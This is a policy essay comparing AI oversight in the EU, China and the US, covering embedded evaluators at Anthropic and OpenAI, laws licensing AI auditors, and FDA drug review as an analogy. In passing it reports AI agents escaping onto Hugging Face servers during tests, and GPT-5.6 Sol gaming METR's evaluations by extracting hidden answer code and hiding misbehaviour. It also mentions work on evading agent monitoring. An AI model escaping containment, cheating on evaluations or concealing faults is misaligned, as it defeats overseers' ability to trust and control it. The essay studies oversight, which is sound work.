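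The companies have a serious legal defence, because Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, calls the Act "product legislation" and sees no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to models still in testing. The Commission maintains that the duty to assess and reduce risks applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Both views appear in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

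The Commission can point to another sentence of Article 2(8), which excludes testing "in real world conditions" from the exemption, because the incident involved Hugging Face's real servers. But the Act defines real-world testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and nobody intended these agents to escape. The Commission's better argument is that the Act's drafters expected developers to evaluate systemic-risk models before first putting them on the market. A duty to evaluate models before launch would mean little if the exemption covered everything before launch.

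The Commission could also avoid much of the dispute by investigating the models that the companies went on to sell. It could ask whether a developer whose agent escaped during testing took the escape into account in its risk assessment for the released model. The research exemption is a weaker defence here because the question concerns a product on the market. Anthropic supplied outside partners with Mythos 5, one of its models that reached the open internet during faulty tests.

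If the companies' reading of the Act is accepted, the Commission would have little power over a model that a developer trains and uses only in-house, however dangerous it is. The Commission's own reading would let it argue for access months before a launch, although the Act sets no timetable for testing that early.

### China's filing before launch

In China, developers need clearance before offering most chatbots to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, and six other bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Officials apply this requirement to almost any public chatbot.

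The developer waits for the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) to accept its filing, so the system works like a licence, although "filing" normally means notifying an authority. The developer first assesses its own model, then sends the CAC's provincial office a safety report, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also gives officials a way to use the model. The provincial office reviews and tests the model before passing the case to the CAC in Beijing.

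Under Article 19, officials can also require companies to explain their training data and algorithms and to provide technical help with an inspection. The Measures do not apply to companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so in-house use is largely outside the Chinese system too.

#### The test standard

A technical standard from February 2024, TC260-003, tells developers how to carry out the assessment. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took over its main tests on 1 November 2025. The developer builds three banks of questions and draws a random sample from each:

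| Type of question | Minimum in the bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety, covering 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The first group of risks concerns "core socialist values" and includes inciting people to overthrow the state, promoting separatism and harming China's image. Other groups cover discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of privacy. No group specifically covers hacking ability, which the classified American test measures.

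The limit on refusals stops a developer from passing with a model that avoids politics altogether. The questions the model should answer include some on China's political system, history and national heroes, so it has to discuss these subjects acceptably.

Sampling makes the pass marks stricter than they look. To pass, a model has to refuse at least 285 of the 300 forbidden questions in its sample, or 95%. A model that would refuse exactly 95% of all forbidden questions would fail about 43% of the time by chance, while one that would refuse 97% would fail about 2% of the time. A cautious developer therefore aims well above the pass mark, but training a model to refuse more forbidden questions may also make it refuse harmless ones.

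#### How officials test and what developers change

Chinese officials test models themselves as well as relying on the developer's results. In July 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that they were asking models batches of questions, many about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the newspaper that the company's model had failed the first time for unclear reasons. The company asked its peers for advice, adjusted the model and passed on the second attempt. The process took months.

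Under the older rules on algorithms, the CAC has 30 working days to accept a complete filing. The Hangzhou case shows that companies can't rely much on this deadline when planning a launch, because officials also test the model and can send it back for changes.

To pass, developers remove forbidden material from the training data, block keywords and train the model to decline certain questions. Some add a separate system that checks answers as they appear and replaces those that contain forbidden material. In early 2025, users of DeepSeek's app saw it start to answer questions on sensitive subjects and then delete the text. Such a filter is part of the service rather than the weights, so someone who downloads the model can run it without the filter.

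The CAC had accepted 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024 and 611 by 1 November 2025. By the later date, another 306 applications had gone through a simpler local registration because they used a model already on file. The CAC publishes the names of accepted services, but not its test results or a list of refusals. The figures therefore show that many companies can launch products under the system, but not how many gave up or how much the others changed their products.

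Newer rules have mostly kept the same filing system and added duties. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law added a general provision on AI development and safety from January 2026. In December 2025 the CAC proposed rules for chatbots that imitate human companions, which would require a security assessment once a service reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

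### How far law limits officials

| | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | On request; access before release is legally uncertain | Before public launch |
| What officials can demand | Documents, source code, weights and employee-level access | Safety report, test questions, use of the model, and explanations of data and algorithms |
| Grounds | Insufficient information, or a systemic risk | A public service that could influence opinion |
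| Published criteria | Detailed procedure, few fixed safety limits | Fixed pass marks, vague political categories |
| Consequence of refusing | A fine or removal from the market | No lawful public launch, or suspension |
| Challenge | EU courts | Administrative review or Chinese courts |

China has published its standard, so a start-up can build the question banks and rehearse the test before contacting any official. The start-up also knows that larger competitors face the same pass marks. The US framework is unpublished and does not give developers these advantages.

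But officials still decide what counts as an acceptable answer. Suppose a developer judges that 930 of 1,000 answers are acceptable, which is above the pass mark. If an official rejects 40 of those because they harm the country's image, the score drops to 89% and the model fails. The official hasn't broken any published rule, and the developer may not learn which answers were rejected.

Chinese law allows companies to ask for a review of an agency's decision or to sue. But the Communist Party leads the courts, and a developer that sues the CAC will still need the CAC's acceptance for its next service. No successful challenge to a refused filing is widely known. Precise numbers therefore do little to restrain an official who wants to punish a company.

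The EU has the opposite weakness, because its officials must give reasons but the safety standards they enforce are less precise. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers still partly set their own criteria for what counts as safe. An open letter that Uuk summarises also objects that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. Companies can therefore set themselves easy tests, and the Commission can be strict with one company and lenient with another.

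The Commission has to justify its choices more fully than the CAC does. Before it fines a developer, it must send the developer its preliminary findings, disclose the documents behind them and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. Judges can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The US export controls on Anthropic also had a statutory basis on paper, but they ended before any court reviewed them.

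European courts offer less protection against an urgent order blocking a launch. The July regulation guarantees developers a chance to reply in writing before a fine, but not before such an order. A developer could argue that the Commission exceeded its authority, because the articles that authorise the regulation cover arrangements for evaluations and fines, not new powers to block products. It would have a reasonable case, but a full judgment often takes more than a year, and suing does not automatically suspend the order. Unless a judge quickly suspended it, the model might be obsolete by the time the developer won.

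## Private evaluators inside the companies

The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to hire independent evaluators. In the United States, private evaluators have depended almost entirely on invitations from developers. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some evaluators work inside the companies, while American states passed laws to license evaluators or require audits. Such laws could make evaluators less dependent on developers and give governments a new way to see inside a company before it releases a model.

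### What evaluators do before a release

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, mainly measures how much work a model can do without human help. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people who train or use it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of outside work. Some teams run their own tests on an unreleased model. Others review the developer's methods. For example, when OpenAI retrained its open-weight model gpt-oss to test how dangerous a malicious user could make it, outsiders critiqued the experiment, which few of them had the equipment to run themselves. Finally, specialists try realistic tasks from their own field and score the model's help.

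METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how hard the first kind can be. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of software task (measured by how long a human expert would take) that the model completes half the time. OpenAI gave METR the final model, as well as a version without safeguards and the model's raw reasoning text. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent program, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

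METR (2026) considered none of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on OpenAI's own scores on other benchmarks, which the company had shared.

### Who pays, and who approves the report

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers, in money or in free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the results. Some testers decline payment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic for its largest assessment of the company, but accepted free tokens. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also given METR access and tokens. METR can afford to refuse fees because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*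 page.

Contracts give developers more control than fees do. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with testers. Under one excerpt, anything a tester produces with an unreleased model is OpenAI's confidential information and can't be published without written approval. Another lets researchers publish results from the publicly available version without approval. OpenAI's control is therefore strongest before launch, when a public warning could still affect the release decision.

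METR disclosed these terms in its report on Sol. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the text. Both sides understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat its work as "robust formal oversight". METR published the report on 26 June, the day OpenAI released the model to its first customers.

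### How much access and time they have had

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators usually got days rather than weeks of access. Most could only send queries and read the answers, and they often could not verify what the developer told them about the model.

The EU Code entitles evaluators to "appropriate" access, which may mean current "best practice", "the state of the art" or something more innovative. The researchers read "best practice" as requiring no more than ordinary queries and minimal information. They think this is enough for a minor update or a low-risk model, but would want evaluators to have access to the model's internals when a release decision depends on the evaluation.

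Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the failures behind the Hugging Face break-in, because they arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks come from models a company already uses in-house, and these risks depend on the company's monitoring and rules as much as on the model.

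METR reached a similar conclusion after testing Sol. It found the model's visible cheating and attempts to hide misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported them. If a later model showed fewer such faults, it might be better behaved, or it might have learned to avoid detection. METR thought nobody could tell which without deep access to the company's internal systems.

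### Evaluators move into the offices

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who has access similar to an employee's inside a developer. METR sent one researcher to Anthropic for three weeks in March 2026, and joined the six-day investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) judged both visits too short, too thinly staffed and too narrow to be a model for regular oversight. A METR employee and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, then spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

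In September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with external auditors or evaluators. The federal government therefore already had a role in these arrangements, though only through the companies' voluntary promise.

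#### Anthropic, METR and Accenture

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR staff had started work inside the company. Six of them received desks, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The company reasoned that it cannot publish all safety-relevant information, because some would help criminals or competitors, so METR should examine the evidence and publish its conclusions.

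Anthropic has a separate partnership with Accenture, a large consulting firm, and works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. Both get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes the Accenture arrangement as a full-service evaluation practice.

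Anthropic says evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is big enough to survive losing one client, so it may deliver bad news more readily than a small evaluator would. But it also earns money by helping companies adopt AI, and a harsh report on a leading supplier could hurt that business.

#### OpenAI's four assessors

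OpenAI announced its version a month later, on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each work within an agreed scope. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control. They will look at training, testing and in-house use, and check whether a model's reasoning would reveal such an attempt (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce has six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

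| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risk assessments, with employee-like access | A set topic for each assessor |
| Length | Ongoing | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo Research |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require narrow ones | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Delay | METR's first big report came out a week after the work ended | OpenAI can ask for one |
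| Ending the arrangement | Anthropic could withdraw its voluntary commitment | The pilots lapse unless OpenAI renews them |

OpenAI's agreements also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Apollo Research considers it essential that the terms also let it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so that readers can tell whether it found no problems or was not allowed to look for them.

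Critics say that OpenAI promised more than it delivered. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had offered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and left out Altman's stronger pledge. Assessors who spend six weeks on one topic see less than an employee does, but far more than they would in a week of queries. A defined question may also produce a clearer answer than an open-ended review.

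#### Can a guest be a check on the host?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic can't take back. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that a financial auditor with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw.

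Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't send its supervisor home, which is the point Gyges cares about most. The social ties are harder to assess. They could make METR's staff reluctant to embarrass friends, but few people without such ties know how frontier models work. METR's reports on Anthropic in October and November give some evidence on whether the ties have softened its judgement.

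### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports and has METR review parts of them. METR's earlier review, of the February 2026 report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risk of AI automating AI research. METR (2026) published its original review and an updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report as they had discussed.

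On 20 October METR published a review of the August report's section on misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

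The reviewers had worked under older terms, with only the internal version of the risk report to go on. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review or cut any part of it. It cut nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

#### Twice as fast

METR's November work went much deeper than the March visit. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, or roughly 27 person-weeks, compared with three in March. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. Anthropic could decline individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

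Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times. They based the estimate partly on a combined index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

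METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) checked what Anthropic had told the public in August. The public report said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic added that it might plausibly have passed that factor. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

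This is the best argument so far for letting evaluators inside the companies, because no one could have known from the public report alone that the company's own estimate was so close to two. METR also published the discrepancy, which counts against the idea that friendship has made it timid.

#### What Anthropic removed

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers got the conclusions without most of the reasons for them. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

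An outsider can therefore assess METR's method and its published benchmark analysis, but can't repeat the judgement METR made in concluding "about twice as fast" from all the evidence. The 80% figure is even harder to check, because Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI, and METR weighed the competing explanations partly with material that nobody else may see.

Anthropic removed nothing in October, when it had a veto, but removed most of the key evidence in November, when METR controlled its own conclusions. The most likely reason is the subject matter, since internal figures on how to speed up AI research are far more useful to a competitor than criticism of a risk report. Anthropic could also redact any non-public information from the November assessment, which is much broader than the "narrow" redactions it described in October. METR had started the November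 assessment two months before the October announcement, so its later reports may show whether the narrower rule applies in practice.

#### The dispute over publication

Kalkar and colleagues warned in November that tensions over publishing findings already threatened the independence of embedded evaluators. The clearest public disagreement concerns METR's redacted assessment. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR reported this reasoning without endorsing it and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

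McCandlish's argument is also partly about safety. If rapid AI research is dangerous, publishing a guide to it would increase the danger. But Anthropic benefits commercially from the same redactions and alone decides how much to redact. Charnock and colleagues suggested in September that developers should have only a narrowly defined right to redact, and that evaluators should keep editorial control so that nobody can remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Someone would still have to decide whether a figure is a trade secret or just embarrassing. A second evaluator with the same access or a public body could do that.

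### How an evaluator becomes a legal channel

An embedded evaluator sees how a developer uses its models in-house, which a government can't control by influencing launch dates. If a law required such evaluators and made them report to an agency, officials would learn about a model months before release without having to test it themselves.

Some researchers would welcome this within limits. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to take serious concerns first to the company's board or another oversight body, and to a government body only if that fails. Kalkar and colleagues go further, proposing that the agency that licenses evaluators receive every full report, including confidential material, while the public gets a short statement of the result and its limits. An arbitrator would settle disputes about access. Evaluators could return a finding of "insufficient evidence", so that a company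 gains nothing by withholding data. The agency would know much more about a developer than the public does, and could use that knowledge in other negotiations with the developer.

According to Kalkar and colleagues, Anthropic floated a narrower approach to Congress. Its draft bill would have the government act only on an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a biological weapon, cyberattack or loss of control that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. This high threshold would protect developers from officials looking for an excuse to intervene, but it would also leave officials with little to do about a finding like METR's in October that a company's evidence of safety was inadequate.

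#### Three laws on verifiers

Legislators call these bodies independent verification organisations. California and Illinois have passed laws about them or their work, and members of both parties introduced the federal FRONTIER AI Act in July 2026:

| | California SB 813 | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Enacted September 2026 | Enacted July 2026 | Introduced in Congress |
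| Who licenses the verifier | The state's Government Operations Agency | No agency named | The US Commerce Department |
| Who must have an audit | Nobody | Large frontier developers | Very large frontier developers |
| How often | No schedule | Every year from 2028 | Every six months |

Under California's law, an organisation becomes a state-designated verifier by showing "expertise, independence, and documented methods". Developers do not have to use designated verifiers, so the law creates a supply of them without guaranteeing them work. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

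Illinois did the opposite. Its law requires a developer to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with its requirements, which include publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The auditor must be competent and financially independent of the developer, but needs no licence. Because the developer writes the framework, an audit may show that a company follows its own rules without showing that the rules are good enough.

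The FRONTIER AI Act combines a compulsory audit with a licence, and would have CAISI develop evaluation standards. Its six-month audit schedule is still slow compared with the industry's pace of releases. OpenAI went from the GPT-5.6 preview to GPT-6.2 in less than five months, so a company could test, use and sell a model between two audits. None of the three ties an audit to a launch, so they are better suited to learning how a company runs than to delaying a particular release.

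### Does a licence make evaluators freer?

A compulsory audit removes a developer's strongest threat against an evaluator, which is to end its access and go without one. Anthropic can currently do this to METR, but once the Illinois requirement takes effect, it would have to replace any auditor it dismissed. A developer that selects and pays its auditor can still choose a lenient one, though, and Illinois has no agency to disqualify bad auditors.

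A licence addresses that weakness by giving someone other than the developer the power to dismiss the evaluator. In California this matters little at first, because a body without designation can still test any model that the model's developer lets it access. Under the FRONTIER AI Act, an evaluator that lost its licence would lose the legally required work at every developer the law covers, a worse penalty than losing one developer's invitation.

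The choice of the Commerce Department makes this risk concrete. The department took Fable 5 off the market in June, and CAISI's new director lost his job after four days, reportedly in part because he had worked at Anthropic. An official who disliked a METR report could question METR's licence by citing the social ties it openly admits. Because such a complaint could be sincere, abuse would be hard to prove. An evaluator that knows this might soften its criticism of a company the administration favours, or look harder for faults in one the administration dislikes.

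Legislators could reduce this danger without giving up licences. A bill in Ohio would create a voluntary licence that the state's attorney general could revoke if an evaluator lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. Published grounds like these, with written reasons and a quick appeal to a court, would make it harder to punish an evaluator for its conclusions. It would also help if several states issued licences and developers could use any of them to meet an audit requirement. The draft Great American AI Act would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, but it would override some state AI laws, which could leave evaluators more dependent on the federal government.

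On balance, the Illinois approach takes a good deal of power from developers while giving officials little power over the evaluators. The FRONTIER AI Act would make evaluators more independent of the companies, but they would then depend on a department that has its own disputes with those companies. That trade would be worthwhile only with firm limits on when the department could refuse or withdraw a licence.

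## Medicines: what a regulator gains by seeing products first

The federal bill to license AI evaluators would let the Commerce Department decide who may audit a developer, but not which models go on sale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a stronger power over medicines, because no company can sell a new prescription drug in the United States until the FDA has declared it safe and effective. Researchers have spent decades studying how this requirement changes companies' behaviour.

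### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company first tests a promising compound in cells and animals. Before giving the compound to people, the company sends the FDA the results, details of how it makes the drug, and a plan for the trial, then waits 30 days. If the FDA doesn't object in that time, the trial can start.

The FDA can use a clinical hold to block a trial from starting or to stop one already under way. Regulations list the grounds, which include an unreasonable risk of injury, unqualified investigators and too little information to judge the risk. The FDA must explain a hold in writing within 30 days. Once the company has answered every point, the FDA has 30 days to reply.

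Human trials usually have three phases: a small one for safety, a larger one for signs of benefit, and a much larger one to confirm the benefit and find less common harms. The company pays for and runs the trials. The FDA comments on their design, inspects trial sites and reanalyses the data, but it seldom tests a drug itself, whereas CAISI runs its own tests on AI models.

The company then applies for approval. The law requires "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that the drug works. If the FDA refuses, it sends the company a letter listing the deficiencies. The FDA long kept these letters confidential but began publishing them in bulk in 2025. The company can correct the deficiencies, ask for a hearing or challenge a final refusal in a federal appeals court.

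Congress passed the 1938 drug law after a poisonous medicine, elixir of sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people. The law let a company sell a new drug 60 days after applying to the FDA, unless the agency objected. In 1960 an American company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, repeatedly told the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. The application was still pending when doctors in Europe linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and required companies to prove that their drugs worked.

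Like the 1938 law, De Mooy's proposal for AI models lets a release go ahead by default when the government's time runs out. Officials could get around the deadline as Kelsey did, by declaring a submission incomplete. She used that discretion well, but such a deadline restrains officials only if someone else can decide when a submission is complete.

### Influence over drugs that nobody submits

Daniel Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2007) argues that the FDA's power to veto new drugs gives it far more influence than its resources would suggest. Most regulators can fine a company or seize its goods only after a product is on the market. A drug company can't earn anything from a new drug until the FDA approves it, so it tries to work out years in advance what officials will want.

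In a 2010 interview in *Pharmaceutical Executive*, "Science and Politics at the FDA", Carpenter distinguished three kinds of power. Directive power is the ability to give orders, for example about manufacturing. Gatekeeping power comes from the veto. Conceptual power is the ability to shape the vocabulary and methods of a whole field. The FDA did this with the three phases of trials, which regulators around the world have copied.

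The number of drugs the FDA rejects understates its influence, because a company may abandon a compound after the second phase of trials if it expects the agency to refuse approval. The news rarely covers such decisions. Some of the abandoned compounds would have been useless or harmful, and others might have helped patients, but nobody can tell which without further trials.

This influence improves research only if companies can predict what officials want. A former FDA employee, writing in the magazine Asterisk, retells a story about Genentech from Carpenter's book. In 1982 the young biotechnology company failed to ask whether the FDA would accept the outcomes it was measuring in a trial, and the FDA rejected the product. The agency now routinely meets companies beforehand and publishes detailed explanations of the evidence it expects, which small companies can read as easily as large ones.

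Published standards don't remove the advantage of being well known. According to Pharmaceutical Executive, Carpenter's book suggests that Merck's reputation for scientific integrity may have made officials more willing to approve its painkiller Vioxx despite early safety signals. The FDA was later slow to act on growing evidence that Vioxx caused heart attacks and strokes.

The FDA's gatekeeping power also depends on the American market for medicines, which is the world's largest and had no explicit price controls when Carpenter was writing. An FDA refusal could therefore make a drug unprofitable everywhere. Carpenter expected this power to decline as other markets grew.

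### Company fees and review deadlines

By the early 1990s the FDA was short of money and under pressure to work faster. In 1992 Congress let it charge companies for reviewing their applications. In return, the agency agreed to review "priority" drugs, which offer a significant improvement over existing treatments, within six months, and the rest within 12 months, later cut to ten. It had to meet these deadlines for nine out of ten drugs or risk losing tens of millions of dollars that paid for staff.

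Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The fees and the deadlines began together, so this figure can't show how much each contributed. Fees covered about half of the $680 million that the FDA expected to spend on new drug reviews in 2008. By the early 2020s they paid for about 65% of its work on human drugs. In the Asterisk essay, the former employee credits the fees with faster reviews and more thorough factory inspections, and writes that the FDA has recently been the world's fastest reviewer.

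The fees give the industry limited influence over the agency. A company pays when it applies, so it can't punish a rejection by withholding the money. The industry as a whole has more influence, because the programme expires every five years and the FDA negotiates the next targets with the industry before Congress votes. Carpenter wanted to keep the revenue but call it a tax and stop tying it to the agency's performance.

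#### Are drugs approved at the last minute less safe?

In 2008 Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. If reviewers rushed to meet deadlines, the drugs approved just before them should have had more safety problems once doctors started prescribing them. The researchers counted safety withdrawals and "black-box" warnings, the most serious kind on an American drug label.

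Carpenter and colleagues originally reported severe problems with 14% of the drugs approved near a deadline and 3% of the others. The FDA found errors in their data. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five black-box warnings but replied that the agency's records were missing many too. The corrected figures, covering 1993 to 2005, were 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of the 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

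The difference is large, but it rests on few cases over 13 years. About 13 of the 88 drugs had severe problems, eight or nine more than there would have been at the other drugs' rate. A handful of coding errors could therefore change the finding noticeably.

A larger follow-up study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011), began by testing whether the deadlines changed when drugs were approved. It used 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 and estimated the chance of approval in each month for drugs still under review. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug's chance was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and nearly 12 times as high as in the eighth. Before the deadlines existed, the chance was lower in the sixth month than in the fourth or the eighth.

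The follow-up looked at the safety of drugs approved from 1993 to 2007. It adjusted for the disease, the year of application, whether the drug had priority status, how many treatments already existed and how many new drugs the company had already had approved. The odds of a later black-box warning were 3.27 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. Carpenter and colleagues suspected that reviewers under time pressure cut short the final discussions about warnings and risk management. They acknowledged that deadlines could still do more good than harm if the time saved was valuable enough.

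The FDA economist Clark Nardinelli, who had answered the 2008 study, also responded to the follow-up. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued that it left out obvious alternative explanations and contained clear data errors. With corrected data and additional variables, they found no robust or statistically significant link between time limits and safety problems.

An alternative explanation is that simple reviews finish early and difficult ones run up to the deadline, in which case drugs approved near the deadline might cause more problems even if nobody rushed. The follow-up partly accounts for this by adjusting for disease and priority status, but a drug can be hard to judge for other reasons.

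There is strong evidence that deadlines affected the timing of FDA drug approvals, but the evidence that they made approvals less safe is suggestive and unsettled, partly because severe problems are rare and a few drugs can change the result. This suggests caution about a fixed testing window for AI models, such as the June executive order's 30 days, particularly if officials face a penalty for overrunning it. The evidence doesn't show that longer reviews would be better, since patients also suffer while they wait for a drug that works.

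### Speed as a bargaining chip

In June 2025 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, announced vouchers that would cut the review of selected drugs from 10–12 months to one or two. The FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* page subtitles the programme "Accelerated Drug Review for Companies Supporting U.S. National Interests", which describes the company rather than the drug.

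A product had to fit at least one of five national priorities: responding to a public health crisis, offering an innovative breakthrough, meeting a large unmet medical need, moving production to the United States, or making medicines more affordable. The last two are unrelated to how well a drug works. The FDA added affordability a month after announcing the programme, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA opens national priority fast track*.

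Several vouchers coincided with price agreements. In October 2025 EMD Serono agreed with the White House to sell fertility drugs more cheaply, and the FDA included one of the company's fertility drugs, Pergoveris, in the first group of vouchers. On 6 November the White House announced price agreements with Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk. The same day the FDA gave vouchers to Lilly's obesity pill, orforglipron, and a higher dose of Novo's Wegovy. The FDA has since approved both.

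Vouchers brought approval forward by eight months or more for several drugs, according to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026), which summarises a Reuters report. For a drug that sells $1.5 billion a year, eight months of sales is worth $1 billion. Lilly and Novo also compete directly in obesity drugs, so each had reason to fear that the other would get a head start.

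The programme drew scrutiny over possible favouritism towards companies that met President Trump's demands, including lower prices. The timing doesn't prove that anyone traded a voucher for a discount, but affordability was an official criterion, so a company could openly offer lower prices to qualify. The president's priorities seem to have shaped other awards. After he signed an executive order on psychedelic treatments in April 2026, the FDA gave vouchers to three companies developing such drugs. But some vouchers went to drugs with a strong medical case, including one for advanced pancreatic cancer.

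#### The objections and the FDA's answer

The main legal objection is that Makary set up the new programme without legislation comparable to the 2007 law that created the FDA's older priority review vouchers. Critics also worried that political appointees might take decisions that should belong to career scientists, because a council of senior officials discussed each application with the reviewers. The scientific objection is that a review of a month or two leaves little time to notice an unexpected harm or inspect a factory.

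FDA's *FAQs* on the programme answer most of this. The council makes only a non-binding recommendation, the usual review teams evaluate each application, and the FDA's drug and biologics centres make the final decision. Voucher drugs must meet the same legal standards as any other drug. Companies must also send manufacturing data and draft labels at least 60 days before the full application, so officials have some of the material for three or four months rather than one or two.

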